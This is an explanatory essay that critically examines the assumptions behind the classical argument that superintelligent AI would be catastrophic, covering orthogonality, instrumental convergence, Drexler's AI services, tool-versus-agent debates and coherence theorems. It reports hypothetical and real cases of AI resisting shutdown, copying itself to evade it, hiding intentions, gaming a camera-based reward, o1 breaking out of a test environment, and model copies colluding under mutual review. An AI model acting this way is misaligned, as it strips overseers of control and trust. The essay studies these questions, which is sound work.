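# Unstated assumptions in the classical argument that superintelligent AI would be catastrophic

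## What is the classical superintelligence argument, and what does it leave undefended?

Between about 2000 and 2014, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed the argument that a machine far more intelligent than people would destroy what people value unless its makers got its goals exactly right. Yudkowsky is a self-taught AI theorist who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Omohundro is a computer scientist, and Bostrom is a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Their argument, now the classical one on the subject, reached most of its readers through Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014).

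Bostrom opens that book by comparing people to other animals. Gorillas are stronger than people, yet their survival depends on what people decide, which he attributes to a modest human advantage in general intelligence. A superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly all cognitive tasks, would have the same kind of advantage over people. People do get to build it, but Bostrom expects them to get only one attempt, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop anyone from replacing it or changing its preferences.

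All three wrote before large language models and had no such machine to examine, so they reasoned from general premises about what any sufficiently intelligent machine would be like. They argued for some of these premises at length. They used others in passing, or built them into a definition or an example, and much of the later dispute is about whether the argument holds without them.

### The argument in five steps

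An agent is a system that chooses actions because of their expected effects on the world. It pursues its final goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals because they help it reach a final goal. Money is an instrumental goal for most people, who want it for what it buys.

Bostrom set out the argument in prose over several chapters, and readers have since broken it into premises; Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, did so in a notation for mapping arguments. In outline it runs like this:

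1. People could one day build a superintelligence.
2. Once machines approach human ability they may improve themselves so quickly that superintelligence arrives with little warning. The first such system could gain so much power that nobody could stop it.
3. Intelligence does not fix final goals, so a superintelligence need not care about people.
4. Most final goals give a capable agent reasons to gather resources and to resist interference.
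5. So a superintelligence with even a slightly wrong final goal would take what people need to live, and the result would be a catastrophe.

Step 3 rests on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named and defended in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He allows a few minor exceptions. For example, a very unintelligent system might not be able to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

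The instrumental convergence thesis, from the same paper, supports step 4. Bostrom claims that some things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and more resources.

Omohundro had made much the same case earlier in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), a paper that appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008. He called these tendencies "drives" and defined them as tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. When he presented the paper that March, in a talk whose transcript he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), his example was a robot that plays chess. Without very careful design, he argued, it would resist being unplugged, break into other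 machines to copy itself, and steal resources, behaving like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". (Bostrom kept the idea but disliked the word. People have good instrumental reasons to file their tax returns, he pointed out, and nobody would call that a drive.)

Both men lean on a piece of economics. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that an agent can prefer higher numbers. An expected utility maximiser looks at each action $a$ open to it, multiplies the utility $U$ of every possible outcome $o$ by the probability of that outcome given the action, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total:

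$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

### The paperclip maximiser

The standard illustration is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, across all the space and time it can affect. Bostrom offers it alongside an AI that counts the grains of sand on Boracay and another that calculates the digits of pi forever. The goals are deliberately silly, to stop readers from assuming that an intelligent machine would have the same goals as intelligent people.

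Suppose the machine's utility $U$ is the number of paperclips. Switching it off or giving it a kinder goal would mean fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to prevent both. It can use matter and energy to make paperclips, or to build and defend paperclip factories. People are potential threats because they might interfere, and their bodies and farmland are also usable matter. All this follows even if the machine hates no one, because $U$ depends only on the number of paperclips.

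Giving an agent a limited goal may not stop it from acquiring resources. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Its utility is 1 if there are 32 good paperclips and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is the probability that it has succeeded. After making them, it might be 99.9% sure. A recount would raise that probability slightly, as would a better measuring instrument or a second recount using more computers. Each check adds less than the last, but as long as no other action has higher expected utility, the agent keeps checking and acquiring resources for more checks.

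In the 32-paperclip case, the agent keeps checking forever because Bostrom has specified that it has only one goal and strictly maximises it. An agent that cared even faintly about something else, such as leaving people their farmland, would at some point decide that another round of checking wasn't worth doing.

### How strong a conclusion?

Bostrom's conclusion became stronger between his 2012 paper and his 2014 book, so the number of premises the argument needs depends on the version. In the paper, he concluded that "we cannot blithely assume" a superintelligence would share human values, or that one with a harmless-sounding goal would leave people alone. The mere possibility of trouble is enough to support that warning. In the book, he argued that catastrophe is what to expect by default. Betz states the book's thesis as "a plausible *default* outcome", while the philosophy paper *Instrumental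 Convergence?* reports it without "plausible". With or without that word, it is a claim about what would probably happen, and it doesn't follow from two theses about what kinds of mind are possible and what would be useful to them. The argument also needs a premise that connects those theses to the machine people actually build.

Readers noticed this as early as April 2012, a month before the date on the journal issue that carried Bostrom's paper. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, published that April, the philosopher John Danaher counted two theses that Bostrom defends explicitly and a third that he leaves implicit. The third, which Danaher called the Unfriendliness Thesis, is that even a superintelligence with a seemingly benign final goal can do things that threaten human existence, because some of the convergent instrumental goals are bad for people. Danaher also complained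 that Bostrom never gives a formal argument for orthogonality and only defends it against objections, presumably hoping that answering them will make it more plausible. Danaher thought one of those defences, about minds too alien to have beliefs or desires, did little more than restate the thesis. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who were sympathetic to the argument, also had reservations. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, they called the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom "intuitively compelling" but "primarily philosophical", and set out to supply some mathematics.

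### A test for unstated assumptions

Every argument leaves something out, so it is fair to criticize an author for a hidden assumption only if the conclusion doesn't follow without that assumption and the author hasn't argued for it.

Bostrom defines instrumental convergence as the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits this into two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help agents achieve their goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that agents are likely to pursue those things. The second does not follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, he says, but he would not rob a bank even if he were sure of getting away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness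 and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe also needs a third, much stronger claim, that agents would pursue these things to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

The bank example passes the first half of the test. Without a premise about what else an agent cares about, we can't infer that it will pursue something regardless of the consequences just because that thing is useful to it. The inference works for a paperclip maximiser because it cares about nothing else. The argument therefore works only if the real AI is like the paperclip maximiser in this respect, which the two theses do not establish. Thorstad makes a similar point about goals that are only slightly wrong. A system that placed a little too much value on people drinking green tea would have an undesirable goal but would not endanger anyone. Step 5 holds only if the error is of a kind that outweighs everything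 else the system values.

The second half of the test, whether the author argued for the premise, is a matter of degree. Authors never mention some assumptions, and state others openly without defending them. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* does the latter in a footnote. It defines an advanced AI's goal system as a utility function that assigns value to states of the world, and sets aside the reinforcement learners of the day, which only maximise a reward signal. The footnote gives a reason why such learners might never become superintelligent, but no reason why a system that does become superintelligent should have a utility function of this kind. Authors do defend some other assumptions, if only briefly or with exceptions. These are not strictly unstated, but they belong in the discussion if much of the argument depends on a short defence.

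The table applies these grades to the six assumptions that critics have pressed hardest. The step numbers refer to the five-step outline above.

| Assumption | Step it supports | Omohundro, 2008 | Bostrom, 2012 and 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is one unified agent | 2, 4 and 5 | Defended briefly | Stated in 2012; defended with exceptions in 2014 |
| It has one final goal, which its makers wrote in | 4 and 5 | Defended briefly | Stated, not defended |
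| It takes that goal literally | 5 | Stated, not defended | Defended briefly in 2014 |
| It keeps the goal while rewriting itself | 4 and 5 | Defended, with exceptions | Defended, with exceptions |
| Its intelligence is a position on one scale | 2 and 3 | Never mentioned | Stated, not defended |
| It resembles a typical member of the set of possible minds | 5 | Never mentioned | Stated, not defended |

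Some of these judgements are close. Omohundro does better on the first two rows than his reputation might suggest, because he gives arguments there, though one can doubt them. In the talk he grants that realistic systems will have conflicting goals (his robot might have to weigh chess against checkers) and that the parts of a system may pull against each other. He answers that such conflicts waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. He expects a machine that can inspect and rewrite itself to remove faults like that until it behaves as if it had a single utility function. He also allows that the first builders may leave the goals implicit in an algorithm, but expects the machine to find them and make them explicit.

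Bostrom, by contrast, mostly assumes a single goal. His paper refers to "the agent's goal", and each agent in his examples has only one. He also assumes that the makers write the goal in, but he marks this with an "if" and presents it alongside the alternative of a digital mind copied from a human brain. The book has a chapter on other ways a machine might acquire values, including reinforcement learning.

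The book defends literalness better than the paper does. An extract published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* describes an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While the AI is weak, it gives useful answers and earns money. Once it is clever enough, it sees that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. Bostrom concedes that the sponsor might not have wanted this, but replies that the AI will do whatever best achieves its final goal as specified. This short argument works only if the AI ends up with the goal as specified rather than as the sponsor intended it.

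Goal preservation is the best defended of the six. Both authors explain why an agent would protect its final goals and list cases in which it would not.

The assumption that intelligence forms a single scale gets much less attention. Bostrom draws intelligence as an axis and refers to levels of it without arguing that the many abilities involved add up to one quantity. He does note in parentheses that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational in every domain, and he distinguishes superintelligence that comes from faster thinking, from many minds combined, and from better quality of thought.

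Bostrom's paper is most careful on the last row, but also most open to objection there. It begins by describing a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form one small cluster. Bostrom borrows Yudkowsky's example of pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress, which assume that an alien would be attracted to the same women as the artist. The example is an excellent corrective to the assumption that machines will want what people want. But engineers do not pick minds at random from that space, and Bostrom himself says in a footnote that orthogonality concerns logical possibility, not what would be easy to build. To connect the argument to the AI that someone will actually make, he remarks that a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. A generous reader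 could raise this row's grade, since ease of construction is at least a reason, but the remark is very little support given how much of the argument depends on it.

His exceptions matter most for the first row, where they show he knew that a single unified agent was one possibility among several. The most dramatic predictions in the 2012 paper, such as self-copying probes that spread through the reachable universe, are about what he calls a singleton, a superintelligence with no serious rivals. He says that agents competing with others of similar power may not find expansion worthwhile, and he admits that rivalry complicates the convergent reasons in ways nobody yet fully understands. The book has a full chapter on outcomes with many powerful AIs and a section on AI that works as a tool rather than an agent.

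## Did the argument need the AI to be a single unified agent?

Calling an AI "a single agent" can be a claim about dominance, that one system gets so far ahead that no rival can check it, or about unity, that the system is internally one mind with one set of aims. The classical texts often make both claims at once, but either can be true without the other. A world government would have no rivals, yet its ministries could still work against each other. A chess program is unified but has no power outside the game.

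The classical argument needs dominance at step 2 of the outline, where the first superintelligence becomes too powerful for anyone to stop. It also needs unity at steps 4 and 5, where all the system's capabilities serve one final goal and no part of it opposes another part's plans. Bostrom combines both in one phrase in the abstract of his 2014 book, where humanity's fate comes to depend on "the actions of the machine superintelligence".

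### Where Bostrom departs from the single agent

In his 2012 paper, Bostrom argues that an agent would want to become more intelligent, but he makes the strong version of this claim only for an agent that has fairly unbounded goals and could become the first superintelligence and gain a decisive advantage. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain. If many AIs sold expertise to each other, more of them would have little use for extra intelligence.

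He doesn't insist on unity either, since he allows that a dominant power could contain factions. In a footnote, he lists reasons why even a singleton, which has no serious rivals, might hold back from developing some technology. One is that it may doubt its own stability, as a world government might if an invention would make rebellion easier.

Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom considers software agents that copy themselves, swap memories and download skills. He suggests that a population of them might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons, and that for some purposes it would make more sense to distinguish its processes by their final values than by their bodies or memories. A thousand programs working towards the same final goal would then count as one. So his version of unity requires shared aims, however many machines or copies are involved.

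Bostrom's 2014 book adds a category for collective superintelligence, a system made of many smaller intellects that improves when somebody adds members or organises them better. Katja Grace ran an online reading group on the book, and her notes *Superintelligence 5* (2014) give a reason to doubt that such a system would act like one quick mind. Companies and governments are slow compared with the people in them. If someone steals chewing gum from a Target store, the company reacts at the speed of one employee, and any cleverness in its response went into its procedures months or years earlier. Bostrom expects digital minds to coordinate more easily, because copies of one mind could have well-aligned goals. He also thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so a world that starts with a loose network might not stay that way.

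### Drexler's AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) describes a form of advanced AI that requires neither dominance nor unity. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, wrote the report at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. He accepted that AI would reach superintelligent levels and might speed up its own development enormously, but he disputed that any of this had to happen inside one agent.

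Drexler starts from how AI research works. People devise training algorithms, build benchmarks, search for better network designs and design chips. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none requires a system that can do everything. If developers automate them one after another, progress speeds up, and the better tools help to automate the remaining tasks. In the limit, this produces the runaway improvement feared in the classical argument. But the research process as a whole is what improves, so no single system has to rewrite itself, and each released product can stay exactly as its makers tested it.

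Drexler then redescribes general intelligence in the same way. A generally intelligent system can acquire new abilities, and a set of development services could do the same. When a client asked for something new, the services would work out what the client meant, then design, test and deliver a system, and upgrade it later. He calls the end point comprehensive AI services, a pool that is general as a whole without any single service having to be.

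Most of the products would do bounded tasks. His favourite example is translation, which ends once the system has produced the translated text. A superhuman translator might need extensive knowledge of psychology, history and engineering, but if its developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, it will use its computation to translate rather than to conquer the world, which would not improve the translation.

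In this scheme, agents are one kind of end product among others. Drexler agrees that people will want some systems that plan and act in the world, but denies that they need a general, self-modifying one. People had argued that such an agent was unavoidable because self-improving AI would turn into one anyway. Drexler answers that improvement can be spread over a research process. People had also argued that the agent would be too valuable not to build, and he answers that a client can order anything useful it would do as a service.

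Drexler also disputes the idea that the AI would be a single agent. He reports that people in informal discussions of AI safety widely assumed that a system of rational agents amounts to one big agent. They could appeal to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions must act as if it maximises expected utility. Drexler thinks the theorem establishes very little. A system that never does anything meets the conditions, and so does one that acts only once. Even if every member of a group maximises some utility function, the group need not maximise one.

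A variant of Omohundro's driver, who circled between three cities, shows how this can happen. Put three perfectly consistent passengers in the car and let them vote:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger 1 | Memphis | New York | Chicago |
| Passenger 2 | New York | Chicago | Memphis |
| Passenger 3 | Chicago | Memphis | New York |

Suppose three passengers steer a car by majority vote. Two prefer Memphis to New York, two prefer New York to Chicago, and two prefer Chicago to Memphis. The car goes in circles, even though each passenger's preferences are consistent. A single machine with circular preferences could rewrite them to save fuel. The passengers also want to save fuel, but each prefers a different solution, and any solution gives one of them their last choice. They may still strike a deal if circling wastes enough fuel. Whether they do depends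 on their bargaining power and whether they can talk to each other, and consistency alone doesn't settle either.

Drexler thinks it is often good for AI services to disagree. A client can ask one service to propose a plan and a rival service to find what is wrong with it. Treating the two as a single entity assumes that the client can't consult them separately.

Drexler concedes, though, that services can be combined into a unitary agent of just the kind Bostrom worried about, and he sees "no bright line" between safe services and dangerous agents. He even thinks somebody will probably build such an agent unless others actively prevent it. But he expects the world to have superintelligent services for security, monitoring and design before then, so the agent would face strong rivals. His case against a unified agent becoming dominant is therefore better than his case against one existing.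 A dangerous agent with one set of aims could well exist in the world he describes, but it would have trouble taking over.

### Garfinkel's "brain in a box"

Ben Garfinkel, another researcher at the institute, also focused on what the world would look like when the first human-level system arrives. In a 2020 podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he objected that many presentations of the classical argument assume a "brain in a box" scenario, a phrase he borrowed from Yudkowsky. In this scenario, for years there are only narrow AI systems that hardly change the world, such as self-driving cars and software that reads medical scans. Then, within perhaps a day or a month, somebody has a single system that is about as good as a person at nearly everything.

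Garfinkel separates this jump to human-level AI from the intelligence explosion that would follow it. The classical authors wrote at length about how quickly a human-level system might become superintelligent, but mostly treated the jump to human level as background. That jump matters a great deal for dominance, because a human-level system that arrives while other AIs are still primitive starts out ahead of them. Garfinkel makes the same point about AI research. If one system contributes more to AI progress than all other AIs combined, its lead may well grow, but a large jump must already have happened to put it in that position.

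He describes two other ways AI could develop. In what he calls smooth expansion, AI systems take over more human tasks each year, and individual systems gradually become more general. By the time one system could do everything a person can, it would already be far better than people at most things, and it would exist alongside many other very capable systems. In the second, which he takes from Drexler, highly general systems never become very important, because specialised systems often work better. It was easier at the time to make a separate program for each Atari game than one that played them all, and workers in large economies specialise too. He thought the most likely outcome might be a messy mixture that is hard to describe.

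His interviewer, Howie Lempel, asked why AI that is good at science wouldn't lead straight to a sudden jump. Garfinkel answered that "doing science" consists of many tasks. Making computer chips, for example, involves designing the chips, designing and building the factories, and finding the materials, and a chip company's staff perform many different mental tasks. If AI takes over these tasks a few at a time, science will be automated gradually rather than in a single year.

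Gradual progress would give people time to prepare and would show them small failures before large ones. Garfinkel mentioned a simulated robotic gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it only looked as if it was handling the object. Lempel worried that a very clever AI would hide its bad intentions until it was strong enough to act on them. Garfinkel replied that less competent systems would have tried deception earlier and done it badly, so people would know about the problem. That seems right if ability grows smoothly, but people can know about a problem without solving it, and Garfinkel himself gave the example of climate change.

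He put the chance of a very large jump below 10%, though he called the number somewhat made up. He thought a better argument from evolution could raise it. Fairly few genetic changes separate the apes that made crude tools from the humans who went to the Moon, and if AI development works similarly, it could seem to stand still and then leap.

### Would agents beat tools?

Drexler and Garfinkel both allow for a world in which AI mostly gives advice or does bounded jobs. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed an earlier version of this idea, in which advanced AI could work like Google Maps. The program calculates which route scores best and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to follow it. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the result. Karnofsky thought that if programmers can separate the calculation from the action,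 they can leave out the action and still get most of the benefit.

The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), replied that tools would lose to agents for two reasons. His economic argument is about the person who has to approve each action. Suppose this person accounts for a share $h$ of the time that each decision takes. Even if the machine's part becomes instantaneous, the whole process speeds up by a factor of at most

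$$\frac{1}{h}$$

If a human supervisor takes up half of a trading system's decision time, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast, and a competitor who removes the supervisor has no such limit. The supervisor may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. From around 2007, according to Gwern, human blunders increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square.

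He also argues that agency makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and when to look something up will give better answers than one that can't. He offers a short proof that an agent is never worse than a tool, provided that it has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, because it can always decline to act and do what the tool does.

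The economic argument is good, but it applies better to tactical decisions than to strategic ones. Drexler accepts that markets and battlefields reward quick reactions, which pushes people to hand tactical control to AI. He sees much less pressure to hand over strategic decisions, because they are slower, the stakes are higher, and people have time to evaluate advice.

The argument from intelligence relies on a very broad sense of "action". Gwern's list of useful actions includes attention, the mechanism by which a neural network gives more weight to the relevant parts of its input. Translation programs use attention, and nobody expects that to make them resist being switched off. One of Drexler's bounded services can make choices of this sort, and making them doesn't give it a final goal in the outside world.

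In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom in Oxford, got closer to the classical worry. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they have, those resources include the tool itself, which is clever and could improve itself. The best plan may therefore be to turn the tool into an agent and let it pursue the goal. This could happen without the tool wanting to be free, as long as it answers the question well and the person follows its advice.

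None of these arguments shows that the resulting agents would share a goal, or that one of them would be far ahead of the rest. If a thousand firms remove their human supervisors, the result is a thousand competing autonomous agents.

### What developers have built so far

As of late 2026, the leading AI products are general models. One model translates, writes software and proves theorems, and developers fit it to a particular job with instructions, tools or some extra training. Drexler had instead expected tasks such as translation, theorem proving and aircraft design to run on largely separate systems.

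Gwern's economic forecast has been more accurate. The companies that make these models sell them as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that the labs build agents because users want them. They also argue that training for effectiveness tends to make a model more driven, whether or not its developers want a docile tool. One of their examples is OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a test that wasn't working. This shows a model taking initiative to finish the job it was given, but it is weak evidence that the model had a lasting goal of its own.

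Still, Drexler was right that a released model is normally a fixed object. Its successor comes out of a company's research process, in which AI does a growing share of the work but people still run the training and decide what to release. Garfinkel's objection to the "brain in a box" scenario also looks strong, because the scenario starts in a world where AI is narrow and makes little difference, which is no longer the case. Several companies now have general models of broadly similar strength, so no single system dominates. A sudden jump could still happen, but it would have to put one system ahead of competitors that are already very capable, and keep it ahead as they tried to catch up.

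Unity is harder to judge because thousands of instances of a model may be running at once, each with its own instructions and its own record of what has happened so far. One may write code while another looks for bugs in it and a third assigns the tasks. Whether this is one agent or thousands depends on whether we count models or conversations.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from this arrangement in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform any task people routinely can, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it. In their example, a group of agents produces a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent coordinates the work, another searches for news and company filings, another pulls the figures out of the documents, and another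 runs the analysis in code.

The example is already outdated, since a general model with a search engine and a place to run code can now do all four jobs. The evidence that individual agents are too weak for long work is outdated too. Tomašev and colleagues cite a limit of under three hours for most models on software tasks, but models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their argument from cost is stronger. The best model is too expensive for most purposes, so businesses use cheaper ones where those are good enough and need something to send each task to the right model.

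Two of their suggestions count against the more relaxed reading of Drexler. They think a patchwork could become generally intelligent quite suddenly if somebody introduced a much better program for dividing up tasks among existing agents. This would bring back some of the surprise in Garfinkel's "brain in a box" scenario, even though the agents themselves were not new. People might not notice at first, because they would be testing the agents one at a time. They also point out that a group can have aims that differ from those of its members, as a corporation does. Drexler showed that a collection of services need not add up to one agent, but it still might, and tests of individual models would not detect this because the unity would exist only at the level of the group.

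### Do copies of one model make one agent?

Copies of the same model look like the easiest way for a group of AIs to act as a single agent. Tomašev and colleagues list shared origins among the advantages that AI groups have over human ones. Their members may be instances of a single model, which reduces conflict within the group, and a coordinator can deal with each member directly instead of through layers of managers. Copies also make the group harder to stop. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) warns that copies of an agent on other machines may carry on after the original is shut down, because the shutdown message never reaches them.

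Identical copies of an AI can still have conflicting goals if each copy's goal refers to itself. Two copies of a paperclip maximiser have the same goal, which is for the world to contain more paperclips, no matter which copy makes them. Two copies of a chess program playing each other have conflicting goals, because each is trying to win for its own side. Classical authors usually wrote utility functions over states of the world, which makes all copies allies by definition. An instance of a present-day model that tries to complete its own task, or to get a good mark for its own answer, is closer to the chess program.

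Even then the copies might cooperate. Drexler reports an argument that advanced agents with the same knowledge, objectives and way of making decisions would be equivalent in practice, so using one to check another would be pointless. His remedy is to give the checker different training and information, no memory of past dealings, and rewards for finding faults. He adds that a fixed program that only maps inputs to outputs can't negotiate with anyone. This is less reassuring when the program is a language model that reads messages from other instances.

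Experiments could settle how far this goes for a particular model. One experiment would have a model's work reviewed by a second instance of the same model and by another company's model, after checking that both reviewers are equally good at spotting faults. If the second instance lets more misconduct through, the copies are to some extent on the same side. Steps 4 and 5 then apply to all of them together, much as Bostrom's "functional soup" suggests, and the model would be dominant if its copies collectively outclassed its rivals. If the second instance doesn't let more through, developers can use copies to police each other, and anyone predicting catastrophe has to explain how agents with different aims would together overpower people.

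## Must a highly intelligent system pursue one final goal?

Steps 4 and 5 of the classical argument work only if the superintelligence, like the paperclip maximiser, has nothing to weigh against its goal. Bostrom mostly assumed this, but Omohundro argued that a system clever enough to redesign itself would end up with a single utility function, even if its aims were messy at first.

### The argument from self-improvement

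Omohundro's driver, who circles between three cities and wastes fuel, has a fault that other agents can exploit. Traders take money from a competitor with circular preferences, and natural selection favours animals that exploit another species' mistakes. But these pressures only correct faults that a rival is currently exploiting. Omohundro expected a self-improving machine to go further. It could inspect its own design for every fault that anyone might ever exploit, and repair them all in advance if the repairs didn't take too many resources. It would also expect its future versions to modify themselves, so it would have a reason to write down their goals exactly. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes rational systems as "a kind of attracting surface" that self-improving systems move towards wherever they start.

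Even if Omohundro is right, a single utility function can include many goals. A robot's utility function could give three points for each game of chess and two for each game of checkers. It could also include points for music, friendship and leaving people alive. Consistency only requires the agent to rank the possible combinations in a stable order. The paperclip maximiser's function is dangerous because it leaves out nearly everything, and nothing in his argument implies that a machine would tend to leave things out.

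### What the theorem proves

Omohundro relied on the theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns an agent choosing between options that may involve chance, and it sets four conditions:

- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B for the agent, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
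- **Independence.** If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble with A as one of the prizes to the same gamble with B in A's place.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, the agent will risk getting C for a high enough chance of A, and will stick with B if the chance of A is low enough.

The theorem shows that an agent meets all four conditions if and only if some utility function exists such that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The numbers come from the agent's own choices. Say it likes Memphis best and Chicago least, and give these utilities of 1 and 0. Now offer it New York for certain, or a gamble that leads to Memphis with probability $p$ and otherwise to Chicago. If the agent is indifferent when $p$ is 0.7, then

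$$U(\text{New York}) = 0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7$$

The theorem describes agents that already meet its conditions, and it is not about wasted resources or machines. Predicting that a superintelligence will meet those conditions therefore requires a further argument, usually the money pump.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 unit of money to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and 100 units.

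| Trade | Agent now holds | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | 100 |
| Swaps A for C | C | 99 |
| Swaps C for B | B | 98 |
| Swaps B for A | A | 97 |

The agent has approved of every swap, yet it is back where it started and 3 units poorer. After 33 rounds it has 1 unit left.

### Would a machine bother to fix this?

A money pump works only if someone offers the agent the losing trades. Bostrom made this point in 2012 about inconsistent beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. A bookmaker can sell it two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays a dollar if it rains and one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. The agent spends $1.20 and is certain to get back $1. Bostrom argued that an agent that expects no clever bookmakers, or that simply refuses to bet, loses little by leaving the inconsistency in place and saves itself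 some thinking. The same goes for circular preferences, since a driver who never gets the chance to go from Memphis to Chicago will never complete the circle.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales argues that the drawbacks of perfectly consistent preferences probably outweigh the benefits. Keeping preferences perfectly consistent over a detailed picture of the world takes an unmanageable amount of computation, and that effort could go into something more useful, such as understanding financial markets. Consistency is also poor protection against exploitation, since fraudsters and blackmailers gain a lot from people whose preferences are perfectly consistent.

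His neatest point is that even a machine that can see that its preferences are circular has a reason to hesitate before removing the circle. Suppose the machine with circular preferences considers building a successor without the circle. The successor has to lack one of the three preferences, so suppose it prefers A to C, where the original prefers C to A. The successor will then sometimes pay to get A instead of C, and by the original's preferences that is paying to be worse off.

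Bales still expects some pressure towards consistency. He thinks advanced AI may come to approximate an expected utility maximiser in the situations it is likely to meet, especially where people could otherwise exploit it. This is a reasonable reading of Omohundro's proviso about expense, but a much weaker prediction than that of an attracting surface.

### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that completeness is the weak point of the whole argument, though it looks like the most harmless of the four conditions because an agent has to choose something. Offered a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album, people may have no preference. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If the extra dollar makes no difference, their preferences have a gap, and no single utility function can represent those preferences.

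Gaps can also let someone be money-pumped, but they can avoid it. Suppose someone owns the egg and a dollar, and has no preference between that pair and the album, or between the album and the egg alone. They might swap the pair for the album and later the album for the egg, ending up a dollar poorer, but nothing forces them to make the second swap. Thornley proposes that they never take an option worse than one they have already turned down. Having given up the egg with the dollar, they would then refuse the egg without it and keep the album. He shows that an agent with transitive preferences that knows which trades are coming can always follow this rule without acting against any of its preferences.

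Johan Gustafsson, who defended money pumps in a 2022 book, holds that options an agent has already passed up don't affect which choice is rational now. Thornley answers that this is a claim about how agents ought to choose, whereas the argument about AI needs a prediction of how machines will choose. It is easy to imagine a machine that can remember what it refused. Undermining the case for completeness also weakens Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three conditions, because they assume completeness.

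This matters for step 4, where the agent resists interference. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* proposes deliberately leaving a gap in the agent's preferences, so that it has no preference between any short run and any long one. The hope is that the agent won't spend resources preventing its own shutdown. Nobody has shown that such a gap would last in a superintelligence, but the theorem gives no reason to think it couldn't.

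### Any behaviour maximises something

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a more basic objection, arguing that even if a superintelligence does maximise expected utility, we cannot infer anything about what it will do from that alone.

Take any agent at all and write down its policy $\pi$, the rule that determines its action after every possible history $h$ of events. Then define a utility function that gives a point for each action $a$ that follows the rule:

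$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent scores 1 at every step, so no other behaviour can do better as long as every history has the same number of steps. A robot that twitches forever is therefore a perfect utility maximiser, yet it has no reason to take over the world. The same is true of the victim of the money pump, which valued holding C first, then B, then A.

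The construction works because it lets utility depend on the whole history, including the agent's own actions. If only the final result counts, consistency does rule out some behaviour. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* uses such a setting, where the agent values only the state of the world at some final time. An agent that chooses Memphis over New York on one occasion and New York over Memphis on another can't strictly prefer either city. But the claim that a superintelligence will care only about final results needs a separate argument.

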